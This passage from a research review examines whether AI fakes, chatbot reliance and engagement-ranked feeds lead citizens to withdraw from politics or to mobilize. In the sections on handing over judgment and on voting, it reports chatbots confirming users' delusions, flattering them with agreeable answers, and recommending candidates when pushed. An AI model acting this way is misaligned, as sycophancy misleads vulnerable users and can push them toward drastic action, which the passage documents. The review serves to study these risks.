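| Newspaper stops three-quarters of the added error (α = 0.25) | 2 | 6 | 75% |
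| Newspaper stops none of it (α = 1) | 5 | 6 | 55% |

In the second row, the reader relies on the newspaper more even though it has become less accurate. In the third, the newspaper is barely better than the feed and loses its advantage.

This works only if readers believe that the newspaper filters out fakes, as SZ's subscribers evidently do. The readers in the experiment by Adena and colleagues were less sure, since nearly half of them thought a real photograph on a reputable site was AI-generated. The example also leaves out the option of reading nothing, which matters most to the withdrawal claim. If even the best source becomes unreliable enough, someone with other things to do may reasonably stop reading.

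### People without a newspaper they trust

SZ's subscribers are probably among the people least likely to give up on news, since they pay for a newspaper and gave it nearly the highest possible score for trust. The withdrawal claim is more worrying for people who read little or trust nobody, and the experiment provides less evidence about them.

In the registered plan for *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, Campante (2025) planned to compare heavy and light readers and noted that the difference could go either way. Heavy readers, who averaged 11.5 visits a day, made about 0.26 more visits a day. The quiz worried light readers just as much, but their visits did not change detectably.

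The quiz may still have affected light readers. They visited about once every three days, so a 2.5% rise would have been less than 0.01 visits per day. The margin of error was about 0.07 visits, or a fifth of their usual reading. The result is therefore consistent with the same percentage increase as everyone else's, but also with a fall of up to a fifth, which would be the withdrawal that Ovadya and Wehsener feared.

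The results look more encouraging for people with little interest in politics, whose visits rose by 3.4% and who read more about politics and the economy. Readers with a strong interest showed no clear change. But the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and even the less interested readers visited the site about four times a day.

*It's All Fake News!* (Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested a more typical audience of 637 US adults, whose trust in the media averaged 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Most read a short story about a health crisis in an invented town. In the story, either traditional or social media had reported accurately, spread falsehoods by mistake, or spread them on purpose. A comparison group read about the town's harvest festival instead. Everyone then said how often they planned to get news from various sources in the next week.

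People who read that traditional media had spread falsehoods planned to use those media less than people who read that the media had been accurate, but not clearly less than people who read about the festival. On a scale from 1 to 7, planned use averaged 3.05 after the story about accidental falsehoods, 3.14 after the one about deliberate falsehoods, 3.18 after the festival story and 3.50 after the story about accurate reporting. The experiment is stronger evidence that praise for the media attracts people to the news than that criticism drives them away. For social media, the story about accidental falsehoods lowered planned use slightly compared with the festival story, but the one about deliberate falsehoods did not.

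Rasul and colleagues also suggest that cynicism about the media spread to AI as a source of news, because people who had read about falsehoods in traditional media planned to use AI for news less than the festival group did. However, people who had read that traditional media had been accurate planned to use AI least of all, so learning about falsehoods doesn't explain the lower interest in AI.

The two experiments also raised different doubts. The German quiz made readers worry about pictures in general and didn't implicate their newspaper, while the American experiment used stories that blamed the news media themselves. Readers who worry about fakes in general can turn to a newspaper they trust, but readers who think newspapers publish the fakes cannot. The same may be true of people who already distrust every outlet. Nobody has yet given the picture quiz to a large group of such people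 and tracked what they read.

A second trial with SZ will help only partly. In their registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), Campante and colleagues raised the planned sample from about 100,000 subscribers to about 150,000, split into three groups. In late September 2025, one group was to get access to an article on spotting deepfake videos, with a quiz, another was to get an email linking to a different SZ story, and the third was to get no email. The team has finished the trial but not yet published results.

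The design improves on the first experiment because the researchers can follow everyone they assigned, including subscribers who would never volunteer for a quiz. They will also use the group that gets no email to measure how much of any effect comes from merely hearing from the newspaper. But everyone in the trial already subscribes, and the registered outcomes are visits and subscriptions, so the researchers may not learn whether trust fell.

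### More people avoid the news, but since when?

International surveys seem to fit the withdrawal claim better than the German experiment does. Richter (2026) reports in *Bad News Overload?* that 42% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey in 48 countries sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017, when the institute first asked. In the same 2026 survey, 37% said they trust most news, the lowest share since the institute began measuring trust in 2015. Concern about false news rose four points from the year before, to 62%.

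Most of the rise in avoidance came before generative AI was widely available. The share had reached 38% in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Nine of the 13 points had come by then, and the share has since risen by about one point a year instead of nearly two. These rates are rough because the survey has added countries. AI may have contributed to the last four points, but it can't have started the trend.

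Richter connects the rise to the strain of constant bad news, the second of the two causes Wehsener gave for reality apathy. That strain can arise without fakes. People who report avoiding the news in this survey may also still follow it. Someone who turns off the television when a war comes on, but reads the paper the next morning, may well say that they sometimes avoid the news.

Low trust in news does not always come with high avoidance either. In Taiwan, only 25% of people trust most news, one of the lowest figures in the survey, but just 19% sometimes or often avoid it. Between 2025 and 2026, trust there fell by five points and avoidance fell by two. One country can't settle the matter, but if distrust reliably drove people away from news, we would expect more avoidance in Taiwan.

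### The liar's dividend

People who doubt real recordings may also help politicians who want to deny them. The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. Before convincing fakes existed, politicians caught on video had to explain what it showed. Now they can say a computer made it, which sounds more believable the more the public has heard about deepfakes.

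Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. People read or watched reports of real scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians involved. When the scandal was reported in text, calling the report false won back more support than staying silent or apologizing, but it mostly failed against video. The experiments predate today's AI video, so video may no longer offer the same protection. The false denials did not lower people's general trust in the media. A politician can apparently gain support from a false denial without making the public more cynical, so the tactic can do harm even if the withdrawal claim is wrong.

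People also seem to doubt selectively. PoliSciData's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* summarizes two experiments in which partisanship affected people's judgments of real political videos more than their judgments of fakes. Someone who calls a damaging video of their own candidate a fake is protecting a loyalty, and may be more willing to vote or campaign than if they had accepted the video. This is closer to the danger described in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, movements whose members resist outside arguments, than to public apathy.

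Doubt has even been a motive for violence. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* reports that people in Gabon suspected that a video of the president was a deepfake and that the government was hiding something. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and gave the video as one of their reasons. Forensic analysts found no sign that it had been manipulated. The country was already unstable, so the soldiers might have acted anyway, but their doubts evidently did not make them passive.

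A survey of about 1,200 Americans before the 2024 election suggests a milder version of the same response. *Effects of AI Disinformation Content Exposure on Political Cynicism* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a conference talk by Bohan Zhang and colleagues about the results. People who thought AI disinformation was widespread tended to be more cynical about politics, and cynical people were more likely to support third-party candidates and to reject election results. The researchers call this "active withdrawal". The survey can't establish that AI content caused any of it, since people who already distrust elections may be more likely to think disinformation is widespread.

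## Everyday reliance on chatbots: dependence, isolation and effort

People can also become passive by trusting a machine too much. Someone who lets a chatbot do their thinking, judge their quarrels or keep them company may gradually stop managing without it, even if they never see a fake. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily and that one in ten use them for emotional support.

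Dependence on a chatbot could reduce mental effort, contact with other people or political activity, but a decline in one doesn't imply a decline in the others. A student who can't finish an essay without AI may have plenty of friends, and a lonely person may vote in every election. Experiments suggest that people do worse, and often give up sooner, right after a chatbot has helped them. The evidence that chatbots isolate people is much weaker, and hardly anyone has measured how reliance affects political participation.

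### Loneliness and contact with other people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the person liked).

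By the end, people were slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. We would expect this if a chatbot comforts people and replaces some of their friends. But all nine groups used ChatGPT, so a holiday or a change of season could have caused both shifts, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Ruling that out requires a comparison group that doesn't use a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes such a design, in which some people chat with the companion app Replika and others do an activity without AI.

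Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and found small differences. People who spoke to ChatGPT ended up less lonely than people who typed, by about 0.05 standard deviations at most, and felt less dependent on it. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent.

Even these comparisons are not purely random, because the researchers adjusted them for how long people used the chatbot each day, and people used it longer when it had a voice. Six minutes a day was ordinary with the expressive voice, but the text group averaged 4.4 minutes, so someone who typed for six minutes was keener than most of that group. Matching people on time therefore compares somewhat different kinds of people.

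People who talked to the chatbot longer each day fared worse on every measure. They were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less, and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable people had been at the start, which addresses the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people talk to chatbots more. But this adjustment doesn't account for events during the month. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth and also spend more evenings with the chatbot, without either causing the other. To test whether longer use causes these outcomes, researchers would have to randomly encourage some people to talk for half an hour a day and others for five minutes.

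Participants in this trial used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28. About 70% had never used a companion chatbot. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion app, who are the main worry. The trial also measured contact with family and friends, but people can see less of both and still follow politics closely.

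### Effort and persistence

The evidence on effort is better because researchers have compared people who had a chatbot with people who didn't. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on the same three problems alone.

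Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college admission test.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
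|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak students among the AI users. In the second version, which screened people with a short test before the assistant appeared, the gap in correct answers was 6 points instead of 17, and the 3-point gap in skipping could have been due to chance.

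The loss of unaided performance appeared in all three experiments, while the loss of persistence was clear in only two. Lack of practice could explain the weaker performance, since the comparison group had just done a dozen problems by hand, but it explains skipping less well. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary work begins to feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. People may also have been annoyed to lose a useful tool halfway through a job that paid them the same either way. In the later experiments the comparison group lost a sidebar too, but they probably didn't miss it much, because it had held only solutions they had already seen or general test-taking tips.

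How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the improved fractions experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mostly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by the comparison group, who never had the assistant. Those who had it but ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring a chatbot can hardly make anyone better at fractions than not having one, so these people were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although the short test before the experiment did not detect a difference. The people who wanted answers were probably less able or less determined, so these results don't show that hints are safe and answers harmful.

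The participants used the assistant for 10 to 15 minutes and took the final test immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over years. Liu and colleagues cite two longer studies with similar results. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high school students who practiced math with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed to tutor them harmed them less. Barcaui (2025) found a lasting loss among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

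This looks a little like the learned helplessness that Wehsener described in citizens who give up because nothing they do works, but these participants gave up after a run of easy successes.

These experiments don't show whether this makes anyone a worse citizen. Unlike the participants, voters usually still have the chatbot when they need it. In the one comparable political case, Ash and colleagues' BallotBot experiment, voters with a chatbot put in more effort than voters without one. But checking what the chatbot tells them is the skill people can't safely hand over. The reading experiment gives some reason to worry that reliance weakens careful reading, which would make it harder for people to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

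### Handing over judgment

In experiments, researchers choose the tasks. To see what people delegate to a chatbot when they choose their own, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*). Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered, and the same might be true of someone who can no longer do fractions but has a chatbot.

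A transcript rarely reveals a person's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated each conversation from none to severe on three scales:

- **Distorted reality.** In a severe case, the chatbot confirms a delusion, for example that the government is plotting against the user.
- **Distorted value judgment.** In a severe case, the user hands over moral judgment altogether and trusts only the chatbot's verdicts.
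- **Distorted action.** In a severe case, the user lets the chatbot make many decisions across different parts of life.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in more than one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed a user in severe distress or crisis. When moderate cases are included, rates were much higher for some topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe on at least one scale, compared with about 5% of those about society and culture and under 1% of those about software.

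Severe cases of distorted reality are so rare that small classification errors could greatly change the count, which is about 1,140 conversations. If the classifier had wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for 750 of them. Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier's ratings with human ratings and found that more than 95% were within one level of the human's. But on a four-level scale, that includes conversations rated "severe" that should have been "moderate". The count could also be too low, because a preliminary filter missed about a tenth of the moderate or severe conversations.

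These are also shares of conversations, and the researchers looked at each conversation separately. Because one person may have hundreds of conversations in a year, the share of people who ever have a severe one could be well above 0.076%. It could also be close to that figure if a few users account for most of the cases.

Usually the user already held the false belief and asked the chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. On moral questions, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and hardly any disputed the answer. Here the chatbot agrees too readily with what the user brings to it, whereas in the petition and donation experiments the AI had a goal and was talking to people who had none.

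Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. A company that trains its chatbot to earn approval could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. The share of such conversations in user feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot, its users or the mix of people sending feedback had changed.

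### Delusions and drastic action

Some of these users acted on distorted beliefs. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted such a belief or acted on one. In one group of about 50 cases, people had come to believe, for example, that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, or that dead people were alive and stalking them. They canceled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages, ended relationships and prepared public announcements. Others in the study filed documents, moved home or confronted the people they suspected. Some ended up in legal trouble or more isolated than before, and most still held their distorted beliefs.

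In another 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, users had acted on the chatbot's guidance but seemed to regard the action as not their own. Typically they had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that the chatbot had drafted. Many regretted it at once, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurred in these conversations.

A person can thus depend on a chatbot and still take action. A user may check every thought with it, trust nobody else, and then do something drastic because of what it confirmed.

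The cases don't show how often isolation leads to action, though. Sharma and colleagues saw single conversations, so they knew a user was isolated only if the user mentioned it. In some cases the user's own actions had led to the isolation. The transcripts also can't show what would have happened without a chatbot, because people acted on delusions of persecution long before chatbots existed. A chatbot that answers "CONFIRMED" could plausibly strengthen such a belief, but to measure that effect, researchers would have to compare people with similar early symptoms who did and did not talk to one.

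The cases also fall short of the mobilization claim, because nobody was directing these people or gaining from what they did. They come closer to the older idea that isolated people are the easiest to recruit, except that nobody was recruiting them. To recruit such people, someone would have to find them and control what the chatbot tells them. The eight-week experiment suggests that covertly steering ordinary users is hard, but it did not test people who ask a chatbot to confirm that they are being followed.

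### Asking a chatbot how to vote

In 2026, relatively few voters consulted AI about the election, though asking a machine whom to vote for sounds like the clearest case of a citizen handing over judgment. Greenwood's *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,568 likely voters for a foundation linked to American political consultants. It found that 4% had used an AI tool for election information in the past month, 11% had done so during the campaign, and about one in five had ever done so. Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026) presented the one-in-five figure as if it described current habits.

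Results from other surveys differ somewhat because the questions differ. In May 2026, 15% of registered voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). In Britain, 13% of eligible voters asked chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. All of these figures count people seeking any information. Requests for a recommendation are far rarer, as Anthropic's September analysis of Claude conversations showed.

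Many more people get AI answers without asking for them. About four in ten of the likely voters had seen election information in an AI-written search summary, and only 53% of those knew that AI had written it. Someone who typed a question into a search engine and read the first paragraph is hardly dependent on AI in the usual sense.

Voters who consult chatbots often seem quite involved. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates from Trump's Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigration. ChatGPT offered to compare the candidates by his criteria and said it should not tell him how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, a Cornell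 professor who studies AI persuasion, gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his views. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a survey of 1,000 people in March 2026, 56% never used chatbots to learn about politics. The rest most often used them to check something they had seen or heard, and 8% of all respondents had used them to gather material to win an argument.

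Rand handed over an hour of viewing but still decided what mattered, so in Sharma and colleagues' terms he delegated a search, not a value judgment. A voter who asks a chatbot who deserves to win, and votes accordingly, has delegated the judgment too. Both will appear in turnout records as having taken part, so turnout alone can't reveal this kind of passivity. Voters also can't easily tell what a chatbot left out. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select facts that favor the side a user already leans toward, so that people "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more". Johnson himself called ChatGPT "a people pleaser".

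Chatbots also make plain mistakes. For *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), researchers asked seven AI services common voter questions about 63 close races. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or wrong fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline or the day to vote. Error rates varied widely by service. Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three of these answers, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Questions in Spanish went unanswered or produced an error 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions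 in English.

Other tests found higher error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time. There is no single error rate, because the tests used different questions and standards for an error, and a long guide has more chances to be wrong than a one-line answer.

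A wrong deadline from a chatbot can keep someone who meant to vote from voting, as a demobilization campaign would, but without anyone intending it. The effect is probably small. Suppose each of the 11% of voters who consulted AI during the campaign asked one question about how to vote. If 5.9% of them got a misleading answer, that would be about 6 voters in every 1,000. Most would still have voted, because they were already registered, knew the rules from earlier elections or checked elsewhere. People who asked several questions ran a greater risk. Checking takes some initiative, since ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time in a test by the States United Democracy Center.

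In a test NPR ran before the midterms, which Bot Mutiny summarizes, four of five chatbots also produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings. A chatbot that recommends candidates only when pushed poses a different danger from one that steers people unasked, because it mostly affects voters who have already decided to let a chatbot choose. We don't know how many of those voters would otherwise have studied the candidates, copied a friend's ballot or left the race blank.

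### Whether reliance changes participation

Johnson and Rand may have been engaged citizens long before they had a chatbot. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) points out that traditional voting-advice tools may mainly attract people who already follow politics. If users of such tools vote more often than other people, that is weak evidence that the tools increase voting, just as the loneliness of heavy ChatGPT users is weak evidence that ChatGPT makes people lonely.

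Experiments avoid this problem, but the ones on voting have tested special-purpose voter guides, and their results are mixed. *BallotBot* made no clear difference to whether Californians said they had voted. In *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), a test with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used the chatbot reported stronger intentions to vote and warmer feelings toward supporters of the other party, the reverse of affective polarization. But people who intend to vote don't always do it, and participants who have just used a voter guide may say they intend to vote because it seems like the right answer.

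None of this tests the withdrawal claim directly, because a person who consults an official guide for one election is not depending on a chatbot for everyday judgment. No published experiment appears to have given people a general-purpose chatbot, let them come to rely on it, and then checked whether they voted, protested or followed the news more or less than people without one. In the conference paper *Hey ChatGPT, Should I Vote or Abstain?*, Hoffmann argues that using such chatbots can raise turnout, the opposite of what the withdrawal claim predicts.

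A trial in Benin comes closest to the missing experiment. Its public registration, *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, describes a plan to give university students a general-purpose chatbot through WhatsApp around the presidential election of April 12, 2026, and to measure their knowledge, attitudes and electoral engagement. One group would also get a fact-checking chatbot. Benin is a useful setting because reliable political information is scarcer there than in California, so a chatbot could make more difference. But students are among the people most likely to use a chatbot well, and a few weeks around an election is a short time to become dependent on one.

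In the United States, a company could run a stronger test fairly cheaply by giving a random half of several hundred thousand registered voters a free subscription a year before an election, then comparing the two halves' turnout in public records. The sample would have to be large because the average effect could be small. If the subscription made only one person in ten rely heavily on the chatbot, and heavy reliance lowered their turnout by 5 points, the whole group's turnout would fall by half a point.

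## Social media feeds: polarization and participation

Social media offers an older and much larger test of both claims than chatbots do. Twitter (now X) has used machine learning to rank posts since 2016, and other platforms work similarly. In experiments, these feeds have changed how people feel about the other party, what they think about the news, and how much they take part in politics, though not all three together. The best evidence that social media gets people to vote, march or commit crimes comes from cases where it connected them with friends or with others who already wanted to act.

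### How engagement ranking works

A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. An engagement-ranked feed uses a model trained on past behavior to predict how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each post. It combines these predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first, including some from accounts the user does not follow.

Suppose a reply counts ten times as much as a like in a feed's ranking. A dry report on the city budget has a 4% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 4 + (10 × 0.5) = 9. An insult aimed at the mayor's party has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 3 + (10 × 2) = 23. The insult ranks higher even though fewer people like it, and furious replies count as much as friendly ones. These numbers are invented, but a company could promote hostility this way without intending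 to.

Users who see one outrage after another could plausibly get angry enough to join a campaign, or become worn out and stop paying attention, as Wehsener expected of people who watch constant bad news.

It is less clear that ranking favors hostile posts in particular. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement may therefore promote political posts in general, including hostile ones. About a third of the posts their participants saw were political, and about a third of those were hostile.

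Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, compared the first 100 posts that the same users would see in the ranked and chronological feeds. The share of political posts was similar, at 50% in the ranked feed and 47% in the chronological one. But only 11% of posts in the ranked feed came from news organizations, compared with 27% in the chronological feed. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists (27% versus 22%) and entertainment accounts (52% versus 42%).

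### Four ways to change a feed

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a series of experiments. In one, Meta switched some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*).

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

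Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the platform's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes were counted as hostile. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts far down some people's feeds and adding them to others'. Comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

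Gauthier and colleagues tested X's feed algorithm in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed before the experiment and the rest had not, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off separately.

| Change | Affective polarization | Opinions | Knowledge | Activity and participation |
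|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | No clear change | No clear change in issue polarization | No clear change | Less time and activity on both platforms |
| No Facebook | −0.03, not significant | No clear change in issue polarization | −0.10 for recent news | −0.17 for participation; no clear change in turnout |
| No Instagram | −0.03, not significant | No clear change in issue polarization | No clear change | −0.09 for participation; no clear change in turnout |
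| Fewer hostile posts on X | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party | Not measured | Not measured | No clear change in activity on X |
| More hostile posts on X | 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party | Not measured | Not measured | No clear change in activity on X |
| X's algorithm turned on | No clear change | 0.12 more conservative | Not measured | 0.14 more engagement with X |
| X's algorithm turned off | No clear change | No clear change | Not measured | −0.06 for engagement, not significant |

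Effects are in standard deviations, except those given in degrees, which use a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Issue polarization is how far apart the two parties' supporters are on policy.

### What people gave up with Facebook

Leaving Facebook had its clearest effect on participation. Allcott and colleagues asked people which of six things they had done, such as attending a protest, giving money to a campaign, signing an online petition or posting about politics. Those who had left Facebook had done fewer of them, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions.

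Some of that decline was almost automatic, since someone who leaves Facebook loses a place to post. Voting doesn't depend on having an account, and public records showed no clear effect on turnout. The researchers could rule out a change of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, but a smaller change could still matter in a close race.

The result goes against a simple version of the withdrawal claim, in which social media drives people out of politics. Access to Facebook led people to participate more in politics, at least online, and to know more about recent news. It may also have misinformed them. People who stayed off Facebook were slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, by 0.04 standard deviations, though the effect was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

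Leaving the platform also barely changed people's belief that the election was fair, even though false claims of fraud were widespread that autumn. People who left Facebook came to trust political information from Facebook a little less, but their trust in other news sources did not change, so there was no sign that they became more skeptical in general.

Facebook may tire people without driving them away from politics, since they may find a platform slightly unpleasant and still use it to follow the news and sign petitions. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election and combines its results with those of earlier studies. On average, people who left Facebook felt better by 0.05 standard deviations, a very small gain.

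The volunteers in this experiment were unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and only 52,821 agreed to take part and accepted the payment offered for leaving. People who would not give up Facebook for $150 might have reacted differently. The experiment also removed individuals from a network that everyone else was still using. If Facebook makes a whole country's politics angrier, for example by changing how candidates speak, people who leave for six weeks are still exposed to those politics, so comparing them with people who stayed would not measure that effect.

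### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues removed or added hostile posts in X users' feeds, which changed the users' feelings toward the other party by about two degrees out of 100 in a week. They compare this to roughly three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. The estimate for removing posts is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, but adding them had the opposite effect, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Most participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

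The two effects were about the same size, which is odd because the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one group but raised it by only 23% in the other. If every hostile post did equal harm, removing them should have had about four times the effect of adding them. Perhaps each added post did more harm because the extension chose ones that matched the user's own politics. The estimates are also imprecise, so the true effects could differ a good deal in size.

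The results of this experiment and the Facebook one, in which affective polarization hardly moved, are both compatible with a small but real effect. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, which comes to 0.063 over three years. Their margin of error for leaving Facebook ran from a fall of 0.062 to almost no change, so it nearly includes an effect of that size. The conversion is rough because the two teams measured hostility differently.

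Piccardi and colleagues used surveys inside the feed to ask people about their emotions. On a scale from 0 to 100, adding hostile posts made people about 5 points angrier and 4 points sadder, and removing such posts had the opposite effects. We might expect anger to encourage action and sadness to encourage withdrawal, so the same posts could both mobilize people and make them passive. The researchers found no clear difference in either emotion when they surveyed people after the experiment.

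Seeing more hostile posts did not clearly change what people did on X either. People who saw more of them reposted 1.07% of posts, about twice the 0.52% in the comparison group. The experiment was too small to distinguish this difference from chance, so it can't rule out that hostility makes people more active. It also did not test whether anyone voted or protested.

### Why turning off an algorithm may change little

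The people in Meta's experiments had already used ranked feeds for years. When Guess and colleagues switched them to a chronological feed, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil language on Facebook. The switch did not clearly change their attitudes or knowledge. Scimex quotes the project's leaders, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who suggest this may be because three months was too short, the platforms had already been around for a long time, and people also get information elsewhere.

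The results from X give some support to the second reason. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved to the right on several questions. For example, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the other way did not move back to the left.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users followed them. Among people who had just turned the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off does not remove them. If this is right, the null results on Facebook show that a chronological feed doesn't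 reverse the effects of years of ranking, but not that ranking had no effects.

Another possible explanation is that the algorithm has more effect on the kind of people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment. They were older, better educated and more interested in news, and they may have differed in other ways that the researchers could not measure. Only about 1,200 participants were in this group, so the estimates for them are also less precise.

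X's algorithm changed opinions without increasing hostility between the parties. The change was mostly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. A feed can evidently persuade people who are already open to a message without making them dislike its opponents more. The researchers did not measure whether these people became more likely to vote or campaign.

### The election-day message on Facebook

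The best evidence about turnout comes from an experiment with a much simpler message. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook put a reminder to vote at the top of about 60 million Americans' feeds. It contained a link to find a polling place, an "I Voted" button, and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed the button. Another 611,000 people got the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 got no reminder.

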